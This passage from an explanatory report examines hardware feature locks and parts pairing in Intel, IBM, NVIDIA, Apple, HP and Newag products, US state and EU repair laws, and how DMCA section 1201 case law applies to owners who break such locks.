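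Disclosure does not distinguish the successes from the failures either. Intel listed the processors that supported On Demand and the upgrades available for each, and Lenovo told customers that some features would be inactive. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists what happens to a virtual GPU without a licence. The Upgrade Service is a less clear case, because the card in the shop revealed the lock, but someone who bought the computer without seeing the card might not have known about it.

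The more useful comparison is between On Demand and IBM's scheme. Both sold to professional buyers who knew about the lock, and both offered a choice between a permanent upgrade and payment for use. One large difference was how easily customers could leave. AMD's server processors run most of the same programs as Intel's, so a dissatisfied customer could switch to AMD when it next replaced its servers. A bank that leaves IBM may have to rewrite or convert programs it has relied on for decades. NVIDIA's customers are in between. They can buy another maker's cards, but their programs that need CUDA will not run on them without changes.

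This pattern fits the theory of lock-in, but four cases are too few to show that switching costs decided the outcome, because the schemes also differed in other ways. IBM sold ordinary processors that any mainframe program could use, while Intel sold specialised accelerators. IBM's customers could save on software by leaving processors off. NVIDIA supplied a substantial program along with the permission to use it. Both failures came from one company, which may have set its prices badly. Schemes that anger people also get more press coverage than schemes that quietly work, so there may be other, little-known successes.

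A few cases can disprove a general claim more easily than they can prove one. Intel On Demand is a counterexample to the claim that professional buyers will accept a paid unlock as long as the seller is open about it and offers flexible payment.

### What happens to owners when the service ends

When Intel closed the Upgrade Service, owners who had not bought a card could no longer unlock the rest of their processor. On Demand left owners of more expensive hardware in the same position. Intel's published licence format has no expiry date, so features activated with a one-time payment should keep working. But owners still need a vendor to issue a key if they want to add a feature or move one to a replacement processor. Killian hoped someone would find a way to unlock the chips once Intel stopped supporting the service.

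IBM tells customers in advance what they will lose. When it withdraws a mainframe model from sale, it typically ends customers' right to use On/Off capacity billed after use, even though the extra processors are still in the machine. Prepaid capacity usually remains available, subject to the terms of the offer. A company that sells its mainframe must first delete the machine's capacity records, so the next owner cannot use any temporary upgrades left on it.

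NVIDIA's customers depend on their vendor the most. If NVIDIA shut down the licence server it runs for them, their virtual machines for computing would, by default, begin to slow down after seven days. Customers who run their own server can change that period, but they still get their licences from NVIDIA. An owner who paid once for an Intel accelerator may never need to contact Intel again unless the processor fails.

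## How does parts pairing tie a device to its maker?

Parts pairing ties a component to one device by serial number or key, so a replacement works fully only with the maker's approval. Intel On Demand tied paid features to one processor in a similar way. On phones, the owner may need the maker's approval just to restore a broken device to its previous condition.

### Replacing a screen or a battery

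The iPhone is the best-known example. Its screen and its battery each contain a small chip that stores a serial number. Before Apple relaxed its rules in 2024, an independent repair typically went like this:

1. The repairer fitted the new part, which worked in the ordinary sense. The screen lit up and responded to touch, or the battery charged.
2. The phone read the part's serial number and compared it with the number on record for that phone.
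3. If the numbers differed, the phone displayed a message that it could not verify the part as genuine. A new screen also lost True Tone, which adjusts the colours to the light in the room. With a new battery, the owner could no longer see how much of its original capacity was left.
4. To remove the message and restore these functions, the repairer had to run Apple's calibration software, which registered the new part to the phone through Apple's servers. Repairers outside Apple's own network could do this only with a part they had bought from Apple for that particular phone.

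A genuine part could fail the check. When repairers swapped screens between two new iPhones of the same model, both phones showed the warning, although every part was Apple's own. The check therefore tested whether Apple had approved the combination of part and phone, not whether the part was good.

In 2021, replacing an iPhone 13's screen disabled Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising the owner's face. A repairer could avoid this by moving a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one, but that took a microscope and skilled soldering. After complaints, Apple issued an update that kept Face ID working after a screen replacement, so the phone had never needed the restriction in order to work.

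### Apple's reasons and what it changed

Apple's best argument for parts pairing is that a tampered fingerprint or face sensor might let a stranger unlock the phone or approve payments. It makes sense for the phone to accept only a sensor it can authenticate. But this doesn't justify restricting replacement batteries, and it justifies restricting replacement screens only if the sensor is built into the screen.

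Apple has also gone further than this argument requires. In 2016 a software update disabled some iPhones entirely because someone other than Apple had replaced the fingerprint sensor. Owners called this "Error 53", after the message on the screen. Apple apologised and released a fix that made the phones work again but left fingerprint unlocking off, which protected the owner's data as well as disabling the whole phone had. In 2018 an Australian court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for telling customers that they had no right to a remedy if someone else had repaired their phone.

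Apple's second reason is to deter theft. A thief who can't unlock a stolen iPhone can still sell its screen and cameras, but those are worth less if they don't work fully in another phone. Repairers reply that the check also rejected parts from legitimately sold or scrapped phones, and that Apple could have blocked only the parts of phones reported lost or stolen.

The third reason is quality. A badly made battery can overheat, and someone buying a used phone may want to know that its screen is not original. Repairers generally object less to an accurate label than to the loss of a function, since a phone can display a notice that a part is not from Apple and still leave True Tone on.

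In April 2024 Apple said it would allow used Apple parts in recent iPhones. Software released that September let owners and repairers calibrate a part on the phone itself, and they no longer had to give the phone's serial number to order most parts. Apple also said that True Tone would work on other makers' screens as well as the hardware allowed, and that iPhones would show health readings for other makers' batteries with a note that Apple could not verify the readings.

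Oregon's governor signed the first American ban on parts pairing two weeks before Apple's April announcement. Apple had opposed that part of the bill, but it said its engineers had been working on used parts for two years, so the law may have affected the timing more than the decision.

Apple kept the approval step and extended Activation Lock to parts. The lock stops a thief from setting up a stolen phone, and now a part from a locked phone also cannot be calibrated in another one. This addresses the repairers' suggestion about stolen phones, but people often forget to turn the lock off before they sell or recycle a phone. Refurbishers say the locks are sending millions of usable phones to scrap, according to a headline on iFixit's *Consumer Rights* page. iFixit sells repair parts and campaigns for repair laws, so it has an interest in the outcome.

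### HP changes the rules for printers it has sold

A maker that can update a device can also change which parts the device accepts. HP's printers read a chip on each ink or toner cartridge, much like the Lexmark printers at issue in an earlier court case over cartridge chips. Makers of cheaper cartridges either reuse HP's chips or sell imitations that give the same responses. Under a system called dynamic security, HP can use firmware updates to change how its printers check the chips, so that an imitation that used to pass will fail.

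On 13 September 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers began rejecting types of cartridge that had worked before. HP apologised for poorly explaining the feature responsible, called dynamic security, and offered firmware without it. It later paid $1.5 million to settle an American class action and agreed not to turn the feature back on in the affected models.

HP kept the system in other printers, and more disputes followed:

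- In 2020 Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million, partly for not telling buyers clearly enough about the restriction.
- In 2022 HP agreed to make up to $1.35 million available to printer owners in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, in a settlement with the consumer group Euroconsumers.
- In 2025 an American court approved a settlement over a 2020 update to laser printers. HP admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing to most owners, but it agreed to let owners of certain models decline updates that contain dynamic security.
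- Another American suit, filed in Illinois in January 2024, accuses HP of using updates to monopolise the supply of replacement cartridges.

HP sells more than $10 billion of printing supplies a year, so none of these payments was large enough to make the practice unprofitable. Owners may value the option to decline updates more than the money, though an owner who skips an update may also miss its security fixes.

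HP says that dynamic security protects its intellectual property and that a cartridge chip could carry malicious code. Enrique Lores, then its chief executive, also gave a commercial reason in a television interview in January 2024. He described each printer sold as an investment by HP in the customer, and a bad one if the customer did not print enough or use HP's supplies. This model of cheap printers and expensive supplies may well mean that HP's printers cost less than they otherwise would. HP now warns buyers that its printers may block cartridges without an HP chip, so a careful buyer can consider the price of ink before choosing a printer. The owners in 2016 had bought their printers without a clear warning, and HP did not refund the price of the printer when it blocked the cheaper cartridges.

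### The Newag trains

Owners of HP printers at least knew that the printers were rejecting the cartridges, whereas a train operator in Poland spent months dealing with what looked like ordinary breakdowns.

In 2017 the manufacturer Newag delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator. When the trains needed a major inspection in 2021, Newag, the workshop ZNTK Mińsk Mazowiecki and the independent repair company SPS bid for the work, and SPS won. By April 2022 the first trains still would not start, according to the chronology in Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025). SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software.

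iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes what the researchers reported. The original code seems to have counted the days a train stood unused and locked it after ten. A train in a workshop for a long inspection would easily pass that limit. But so did two trains that were waiting elsewhere because SPS had no room for them, and they failed in exactly the same way. Newag got these two running again without explaining what it had fixed. When Dragon Sector examined them afterwards, the limit had become 21 days, and the software also checked by satellite positioning whether the train was near a known workshop.

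Newag supplies slightly different software with each batch of trains, and in one batch the location check shut trains down as they passed through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers. ZNTK, one of Newag's competitors for the 2021 contract, is named after that town, which may explain why the software treated the area as a workshop. Another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, bypassed the lock by disconnecting the positioning receiver.

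Newag denies ever installing anything meant to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It blames faults on unqualified repairers and on hackers who interfered with the control system. It also says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation with buyers of new trains.

Newag's explanation does not easily account for the two trains that locked before reaching SPS, or for the new limit that appeared after Newag's own repair. The argument about motive is also weak. iFixit values the service market for Impuls trains at about $40 million a year, and the Dragon Sector researcher Michał Kowalczyk told iFixit that Newag had charged around €25,000 to unlock a train. However, the technical findings come from people SPS hired, and SPS has its own dispute with Newag. In March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau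 began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains in another region, looking at possible technical measures by the company (*Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*), though opening an audit does not mean the bureau found any.

Newag's legal position resembles NVIDIA's position on its drivers. Newag says that Koleje Dolnośląskie bought the trains but never acquired a licence for their control software, so neither it nor SPS had any right to let someone decompile it (turn it back into code people can read). According to Newag, the Polish competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it saw a private dispute over an operator's failure to secure access to the software. Newag also wanted every train with altered software out of service until a company licensed to use that software had checked it. Because Newag grants the licences, this would have given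 it considerable control over when its customers' trains could run again.

Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw. By July 2024, SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). Newag later brought a second case in Gdańsk that named three of the researchers personally. iFixit reports that Newag is seeking 6,453,000 złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5,100,000 złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and harm to its reputation, a total of over $3 million.

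The copyright claim depends partly on whether the researchers modified the software. European law lets a lawful purchaser decompile software to correct errors. Newag argues in court that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, so it corrected no errors and the exception does not apply. But Newag has also accused the researchers of endangering passengers by modifying the software, and iFixit calls the two positions contradictory. No judgment in either case is known.

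### Bans on some uses of pairing

Newag's white paper points out that, unlike the rules for cars, Polish and EU law does not guarantee train operators a right to use outside repairers. American states have begun to create such rights for electronics. Oregon and Colorado both define parts pairing as using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier. Both let makers identify parts this way but ban them from using it to stop a working replacement part from being installed or enabled, even if the maker has not approved the part; to reduce the device's functionality or performance; or to make the device show misleading warnings about unidentified parts.

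| | Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Goods generally used in the household | Most products that rely on digital electronics |
| Ban applies to products first made and sold after | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Pairing still allowed for | Limiting a battery after it overheats | Keeping a record of repairs; standalone biometric sensors |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day | $20,000 per violation |

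The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) excludes cars, farm machinery, medical devices, game consoles and electric toothbrushes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties only after a consumer complains, and only for violations from 1 July 2027. Violating Colorado's new rules is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) expected the rules to bring in only minimal revenue from penalties and court fees.

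Oregon bans a misleading warning only if the owner cannot dismiss it immediately, while Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) bans misleading warnings generally, and "particularly" those that the owner can't dismiss. Neither law defines "misleading". Apple could argue that its old message was literally true, since the phone could not verify the part, while a repairer could answer that a warning about a genuine screen misleads the owner anyway.

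These definitions may also miss some practices that owners dislike. A printer that accepts any cartridge with an HP chip checks who made the part, not which individual part it is, so HP could argue that dynamic security is not parts pairing. A timer that locks a train after ten idle days does not identify any part.

Washington's governor signed two repair laws in May 2025, one for personal electronics such as phones and computers and the other for wheelchairs and similar equipment. The electronics law, which took effect in January 2026, restricts parts pairing.

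The European Union has mostly regulated pairing instead of banning it. Since June 2025, phone and tablet makers that pair parts have had to give professional repairers access to the software needed to make a replacement work fully. iFixit considers these rules an improvement, but one "watered down" by compromise. A broader directive has applied since 31 July 2026. It forbids makers of listed products from using contracts, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. The list includes servers, but the directive covers only goods bought by consumers, so it would not help a company that owns a data center. From February 2027, a separate regulation will forbid makers from using software to stop people from replacing a portable battery with a compatible one.

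### Could Colorado's law cover an AI server?

Oregon's right-to-repair law would not cover a data center AI chip, because it excludes equipment that has never been offered for retail sale to consumers. Colorado's law has no such limit. It applies to hardware that depends on digital electronics, and none of its many exemptions mentions servers or data centers. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* says the law covers enterprise equipment, including data center servers.

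Suppose a company in Colorado owns an AI server whose model was first made and sold in mid-2026, and one of the server's chips fails. The company buys a working chip of the same type from a dealer. If the server's firmware rejects the replacement because its serial number is not on the maker's list, the maker has probably broken the law. The maker must also offer the company the parts, firmware, manuals and tools for the repair, on terms as good as those it gives its authorised repairers.

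The law might apply beyond repair. The secret key in an NVIDIA H100 and the processor number in an Intel On Demand licence are both unique identifiers. The ban on using pairing to reduce a product's "functionality or performance" is not expressly limited to cases where someone has replaced a part. Read literally, it could forbid a maker from slowing down a chip until the owner pays for a licence. But the ban is part of a law on repair, and a court might well limit it to repairs. No court is known to have ruled on this.

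Several provisions would help the maker of an AI server:

- Makers of tractors and powered wheelchairs have to supply what a repairer needs to reset a security lock that a repair has triggered. Colorado General Assembly expressly left other digital equipment out of this duty.
- The maker does not have to hand over source code, or any parts, tools or documentation if doing so would break federal law.
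- The law does not authorise owners to alter equipment so that it no longer complies with federal or state rules. An owner could not rely on it to remove a function that a federal regulation required.
- The law exempts "industrial" digital equipment without defining the term, and a maker might argue that this includes machines in a data center.

The rights also belong to the owner, so a company that rents AI chips by the hour from a cloud provider does not have them.

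Technology companies tried to remove business equipment from the law soon after it took effect. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure, or systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026), the attorney general could have reviewed a claimed exemption, partly by considering whether the maker sold the equipment under business contracts and not normally in shops. Most AI servers would easily meet that criterion.

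IBM and Cisco, which makes networking equipment, supported the bill. KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026) reported that supporters argued repair information could show attackers how to break into power grids and sewer systems. Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored the state's repair laws, replied that companies wanted to protect profitable repair work. Billy Rios, who researches security flaws in critical infrastructure, thought the exemption could make attacks worse, because the people who run the equipment need the tools to respond quickly. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the definition was too broad, since data centers, power plants and government offices also buy plenty of ordinary equipment. A maker could have claimed the exemption for a product because some of its buyers counted as critical infrastructure.

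The Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13, but a House committee rejected it by seven to four on 27 April 2026. Business servers therefore remain covered. The governor, Jared Polis, supports the repair laws but has acknowledged that they may need further exemptions, including for critical infrastructure.

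## Is it illegal for an owner to break the lock?

In the United States, an owner who breaks a software lock may violate section 1201 of the DMCA, depending on what the lock protects, how the owner gets past it and which court hears the case. State repair laws do not remove this risk, because a state cannot permit what federal copyright law forbids.

### The three bans in section 1201

The text of the law, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains three main bans:

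- Nobody may circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
- Nobody may supply a tool or service for circumventing an access control.
- Nobody may supply a tool or service for circumventing a measure that protects one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies.

A password on a music streaming service is an access control, while a feature that stops subscribers from recording the songs is a copy control. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that bypassing a copy control does not in itself violate section 1201, but what someone does afterwards may infringe copyright.

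The law defines circumvention broadly, to include avoiding or deactivating a lock as well as decrypting what it protects. A tool is illegal if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses plus the violator's profits, or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool sold. If a court treated each card as a separate act, a company that unlocked 1,000 graphics cards would owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. The court can triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or reduce it if the violator had no reason to know that the act was illegal. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of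 up to $500,000.

These penalties make a weak lock more useful to a maker. In the earlier example of the damaged chip, the maker needed a lock that cost at least $500 to break. A one-in-five chance of paying $2,500 in damages has an expected cost of $500, so even a lock that took no effort to break would meet that requirement.

The most useful exception for hardware owners covers interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange information and use it. Someone with the right to use a program may get past its lock to find out what an independently created program needs to work with it. They may also make tools for this purpose and share them only for the same purpose, provided they do not infringe copyright or break another law. A programmer who writes a new driver for a graphics card might qualify. Someone who only patches the maker's driver would have more trouble qualifying, because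 a patched copy is not an independently created program.

### Why a copyright law covers printers and garage doors

Copyright protects computer programs as literary works, including the firmware in printers and garage door openers. A lock on the machine may therefore count as a lock on a copyrighted work, even if the owner only wants to use the machine.

Congress was thinking mainly of films, music and expensive software. Judge Callahan (2010), drawing on the committee reports in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, recounts that Congress wanted companies to offer these online, for instance by letting viewers pay to watch a film once.

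Before the DMCA, competitors had more freedom to make compatible products. *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* (Jeweler, 2004), a report for Congress, gives the example of Accolade, which took apart Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. An appeals court found this to be fair use, which copyright law allows without the copyright holder's permission. Jeweler warned that such reverse engineering might now be illegal under the DMCA even though copyright law allows it, because the DMCA created offences separate from infringement.

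### Lexmark's printers and the unlocked front door

Lexmark sold some of its toner cartridges at a discount to businesses that agreed to use them once and return them. To enforce these terms, which were printed on the box, Lexmark put a chip on each cartridge. The chip and the printer each calculated a code from data in the chip's memory, and the printer would not work if the two codes differed.

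Static Control Components sold a chip that gave the printer the right answer, so that other companies could refill the discounted cartridges and sell them. According to Judge Sutton (2004) in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.*, the chip also held an exact copy of Lexmark's program for estimating how much toner was left. Even the longer version of that program took up only 55 bytes, about as much as 55 characters of text.

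Lexmark sued in December 2002, and a trial judge in Kentucky ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the exchange of codes controlled access to Lexmark's programs because customers could not use them without it.

In October 2004, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. Lexmark had not encrypted the program that ran the printer, so anyone who bought a printer could read the code from its memory, even if the lock stopped them from using the printer. The judges compared the lock to one on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

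The court also doubted that copyright covered the toner program. According to Jeweler, the court found the program too short and simple to be original, and noted that the printer needed it to accept a cartridge. Static Control's chip might well reduce Lexmark's cartridge sales, but copyright law does not protect that market.

The ruling offers owners limited protection, because a maker can encrypt its firmware to block unprotected access to it. Judge Merritt, who agreed with the result, foresaw this and wrote a separate opinion. He wanted the court to rule out monopolies over replacement parts even if a maker closed off other routes to its program or wrote a more elaborate one.

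### Garage doors, tape libraries and the link to infringement

Two months before the Lexmark decision, the Federal Circuit had reached a similar result through different reasoning. Chamberlain made garage door openers with remote controls that sent a constantly changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that also worked with Chamberlain's openers. Chamberlain sued under the ban on tools, arguing that the changing code controlled access to the copyrighted firmware in its openers.

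The trial judge, Rebecca Pallmeyer, ruled for Skylink. Pinsent Masons' *Garage door copyright ruling upheld on appeal* quotes her view that homeowners can legitimately expect to get into their garages if the original remote is lost or broken. The Federal Circuit agreed with the result, holding that section 1201 creates new grounds for suing but no new property right, as Patently-O (2004) reports. A company that sues must therefore show a "reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a right that copyright law protects. People who open their own garage doors infringe no copyright, and Skylink's remote did not help anyone infringe one.

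The court reasoned that ruling the other way would let a maker use a lock to gain a monopoly over parts and service. Citing the Kodak case, it noted that this might conflict with antitrust law. A copyright owner could also block uses that copyright law treats as fair. Under such a ruling, even disabling a burglar alarm might violate the DMCA if there were copyrighted books in the house. The court also pointed to a sentence in section 1201 that preserves existing limits on copyright, including fair use.

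Chamberlain had not told its customers to use only its own remotes. The court did not decide what would happen if a contract had forbidden other remotes. That question matters for products like NVIDIA's, because the company's driver licence forbids customers from bypassing technical limits.

The Federal Circuit applied the same rule to business equipment in *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware* (2005). Storage Technology made tape libraries, large machines in which robotic arms fetch tapes of stored data. Its maintenance software produced fault codes and kept them behind a password system. Custom Hardware, an independent repair company, bypassed the passwords to read the codes and fix its customers' machines.

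Storage Technology objected that restarting a machine copied the maintenance software into the machine's memory, and that its customers had no licence for that software. A trial court ordered Custom Hardware to stop. The Federal Circuit lifted the order in a divided decision, largely because the provision on maintenance and repair allows such start-up copies. Because the repairs probably infringed no copyright, getting past the passwords did not violate section 1201. The judges added that using the maintenance software might breach the customers' contracts, but that copyright law does not protect such contractual rights.

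This is the American case closest to a data center repair. It helps companies that repair equipment more than those that want to improve it, because the copying provision covers only maintenance and repair.

### The Ninth Circuit rejects the link

*MDY v. Blizzard* concerned World of Warcraft, an online game in which players build up a character over many hours. Michael Donnelly wrote a program called Glider that played the early levels automatically, and sold about 120,000 licences for it through a company, MDY. The game's maker, Blizzard, introduced a detector called Warden. It scanned a player's computer before letting it connect, then kept checking during play and disconnected anyone using Glider. Donnelly changed Glider to load after the first scan, and advertised its ability to avoid detection.

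The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that players who used MDY's Glider bot broke their contracts with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. Under the Federal Circuit's rule, the lack of infringement would probably have ended the DMCA claim. The Ninth Circuit still found that selling Glider violated section 1201, because Blizzard's Warden software controlled access to a copyrighted work and MDY marketed Glider as a way around it.

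The work in question was the live game, with its changing scenes and sounds, which players could reach only through Blizzard's servers. The court treated the code on the player's own disk differently. Players could read that code without going through Warden, just as Lexmark's customers could read the printer program, so Warden did not control access to it.

Callahan gives several reasons for rejecting the link to infringement. Only the ban on tools for defeating copy controls mentions a right of the copyright owner. The law's examples of circumvention, descrambling and decrypting, don't necessarily involve infringement. Congress also created a process for exempting lawful uses from the ban, which would be unnecessary if breaking a lock for a lawful use were always legal.

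The last argument is strong, and the Ninth Circuit's reading fits the wording of the law better than the Federal Circuit's. But that reading lets makers use a law against piracy where no piracy is involved. The Ninth Circuit judges thought the Federal Circuit's concerns about monopoly were mainly for Congress to address, but said they would consider how section 1201 interacts with antitrust law if a later case raised the question. This case did not raise it, because MDY did not sell a competing game.

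The court also did not decide whether the interoperability exception could have protected Glider. MDY first raised the exception when it asked for a rehearing, which was too late, according to the amended opinion in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc., et al* on Justia.

### How far the split goes

The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent cases, and it heard the Chamberlain and Storage Technology suits because they included patent claims. On copyright questions, it follows the law of the region where a case began, so its rule does not bind other appeals courts, and in a case from California it would have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit adopted the Federal Circuit's approach in 2010 but withdrew that opinion and decided the case on other grounds, as Callahan notes. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the disagreement.

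The disagreement may not change the result in many hardware cases. The Ninth Circuit accepted the reasoning in Lexmark, so a court there could also have ruled for Skylink if homeowners could read the opener's firmware without a remote. The disagreement matters most when a maker has encrypted its firmware and the owner has a lawful reason to bypass the encryption.

### What patents and free speech add

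Lexmark later used patent law to sue companies that refilled its discounted cartridges. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, whatever restrictions it tries to impose. Lexmark could still sue customers who broke their agreement to return the cartridges, but it could not use its patents against Impression Products, which had made no such agreement. Techdirt's *Strike Three* counts this as the third time Lexmark had tried and failed to block cheaper cartridges with intellectual property law.

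The decision means a chip maker cannot use its patents to control what a buyer does with a chip. Section 1201 has no similar rule ending the maker's rights at sale, so a technical lock can still restrict the buyer.

In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), two engineers argued that section 1201 violates the right to free speech. Matthew Green studies computer security, and Andrew Huang wanted to sell a device for editing protected video. They said the law prevents a great deal of protected speech, such as research and commentary that require access to locked works, and that the exemption process makes people ask the government for permission to speak. The appeals court for the District of Columbia rejected this challenge to the law as a whole because it found too little evidence that the law's effects on speech were substantial compared with its many legitimate uses. A free-speech defence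 is still possible in a particular case, for example by a researcher who publishes an explanation of how a lock works.

### Exemptions every three years

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which groups of lawful users may break access controls. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is likely to interfere with lawful uses over the next three years.

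The latest exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, according to the Library of Congress (2024). The Register had recommended more than two dozen, and the Librarian adopted them all, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists these for repair:

| Equipment | What the exemption allows |
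|---|---|
| Devices designed mainly for consumers | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair |
| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnosis, repair and modification |
| Medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair |
| Food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair |

The exemption for food equipment was new in 2024. The campaign group Public Knowledge and iFixit had asked for a much wider one, covering commercial and industrial equipment generally. The federal antitrust agencies supported a wider exemption that included business computer equipment, but the Librarian approved only the part on food. Data center servers therefore have no repair exemption of their own. Other exemptions cover security research and "jailbreaking", or removing a device's restrictions on which programs it can run. The jailbreaking exemptions apply to phones, smart televisions,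 voice assistants and routers, but not to graphics cards.

Under Section 1201, an exemption lifts only the ban on breaking a lock and is expressly no defence to a claim under the bans on tools for breaking locks. A hospital technician may bypass the lock on a scanner to fix it, but a company that sells a program for doing so cannot rely on the exemption. Owners have to find their own way past the lock, which few people can do with a modern chip. The bans on tools also cover services, so it is less clear how far the exemptions protect a business that breaks locks for its customers.

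The medical exemption has faced the most opposition. Two manufacturers' associations sued over it and lost in the appeals court for the District of Columbia on 1 September 2026. In *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (Law.co, 2026), the court accepted the Librarian's view that repair is likely to be fair use. Repairers use the software to restore a broken machine rather than to operate one that works. The software is functional rather than artistic, and it has no market apart from the machine. The manufacturers were losing repair business to competitors, but that is not a loss in the market for the software.

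However, the judges decided only that the Librarian had acted reasonably on the evidence. The manufacturers argued that some of the software existed specifically for repairs and had its own market, but they had given the Librarian no evidence of this. They might do better next time with stronger evidence.

The next round is under way, and any exemptions it produces will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register reviewed 43 petitions for renewal and intends to recommend keeping every current exemption except the medical one, which must go through the full process again. The Office sorted that exemption and the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes, one of them for repair. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027, and replies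 on 22 March.

### Removing a performance cap from a graphics card

Suppose a company owns 1,000 graphics cards like NVIDIA's CMP 170HX mining card, which is capped at a small fraction of the speed its hardware allows for ordinary arithmetic. One of the company's engineers finds a way to remove the cap. No known court decision addresses such a case, but the earlier decisions suggest how a court might rule.

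The engineer may be able to remove the cap by changing a setting on the card. If anyone can read the card's firmware, the Sixth Circuit would probably find that the cap does not control access to it. The Federal Circuit would ask what copyright the engineer had infringed, and doing arithmetic faster does not infringe any. In the Ninth Circuit, the firmware would be like the game code on a player's disk. The vendor would have no equivalent of Blizzard's live game, because it has no copyright in the results of its customers' calculations.

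A signature check does little to change this, because it stops the card from running altered firmware but does not stop anyone from reading the original. The vendor could reply that the Librarian has granted exemptions for jailbreaking phones, which would be unnecessary if section 1201 did not cover locks on what a device can run. The exemptions show that the Copyright Office takes seriously the possibility that section 1201 covers such locks, though a court might disagree.

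If the engineer has to install altered firmware on all 1,000 cards, the company makes 1,000 modified copies of the vendor's program. A licence like NVIDIA's forbids this, so the company may be infringing copyright whether or not it violates section 1201. The copying also gives the vendor the link between circumvention and infringement that the Federal Circuit requires for a section 1201 claim.

The owner faces the most legal risk when the firmware is encrypted. Section 1201 names decryption as a form of circumvention, and there is no unprotected way to reach the code. In the Ninth Circuit, it would probably not matter that the owner only wanted its own cards to run faster.

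| How the engineer removes the cap | Sixth Circuit | Federal Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a setting; anyone can read the firmware | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| Installs altered copies of readable firmware | Probably legal | Uncertain | Probably legal |
| Decrypts the firmware | Probably illegal | Depends on a link to infringement | Probably illegal |

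The table covers only section 1201. In every row, the company may also have broken its licence. The Ninth Circuit's column matters most for NVIDIA's customers because, under the licence, most disputes that reach a court are heard in California.

A vendor can therefore improve its legal position by redesigning the lock, for example by encrypting the firmware and making the card require a new decryption key every month. The Ninth Circuit treated Warden's repeated checks as an access control, and held that such a control can cut off access later as well as block it at the start. A card that stopped working when its key expired would fit that description well.

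None of the current exemptions clearly helps the company. The exemption for consumer devices might cover a gaming card, but not a data center card. It also covers only repair, which the regulation defines as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. Removing a cap that was there when the company bought the card would not qualify. If the vendor added the cap later through an update, the company could argue that it was restoring the original specifications, but the vendor could answer that the update was an authorised change.

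If the engineer sells the method to other owners, the bans on tools apply. A program that only removes the cap would fail the tests of purpose and commercial use, so the seller would have to show that the cap does not control access to a copyrighted work. A program that evades a detector without changing the vendor's files, as some mining software might, would resemble Glider. But NVIDIA's mining limiter slowed calculations rather than blocking access to a copyrighted work, so a claim under section 1201 would have been harder for NVIDIA than for Blizzard. NVIDIA is not known to have brought such a claim against the makers of unlocking software.

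### Locks that a government requires

If a government required the cap, an owner who removed it could face separate penalties under the rule that imposed it. An export rule could forbid tampering with a chip's location check, for example, and the government would not have to prove that the check guarded a copyrighted work. An exemption from the Librarian would be no defence, because it lifts only the copyright ban. If the lock also protected encrypted firmware, the vendor might be able to sue the owner as well under section 1201.

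Section 1201 itself requires one such lock. Since 2000, new consumer video cassette recorders have had to respond to a copy-protection signal, either by not recording or by making a badly distorted recording. Selling a recorder that does not respond to the signal counts as supplying an illegal tool. Companies may use the signal on pre-recorded tapes and pay-per-view programmes, for example, but not to stop people from taping free broadcasts. A company that uses the signal unlawfully can owe the same statutory damages as someone who breaks a lock, $200 to $2,500 for each violation.

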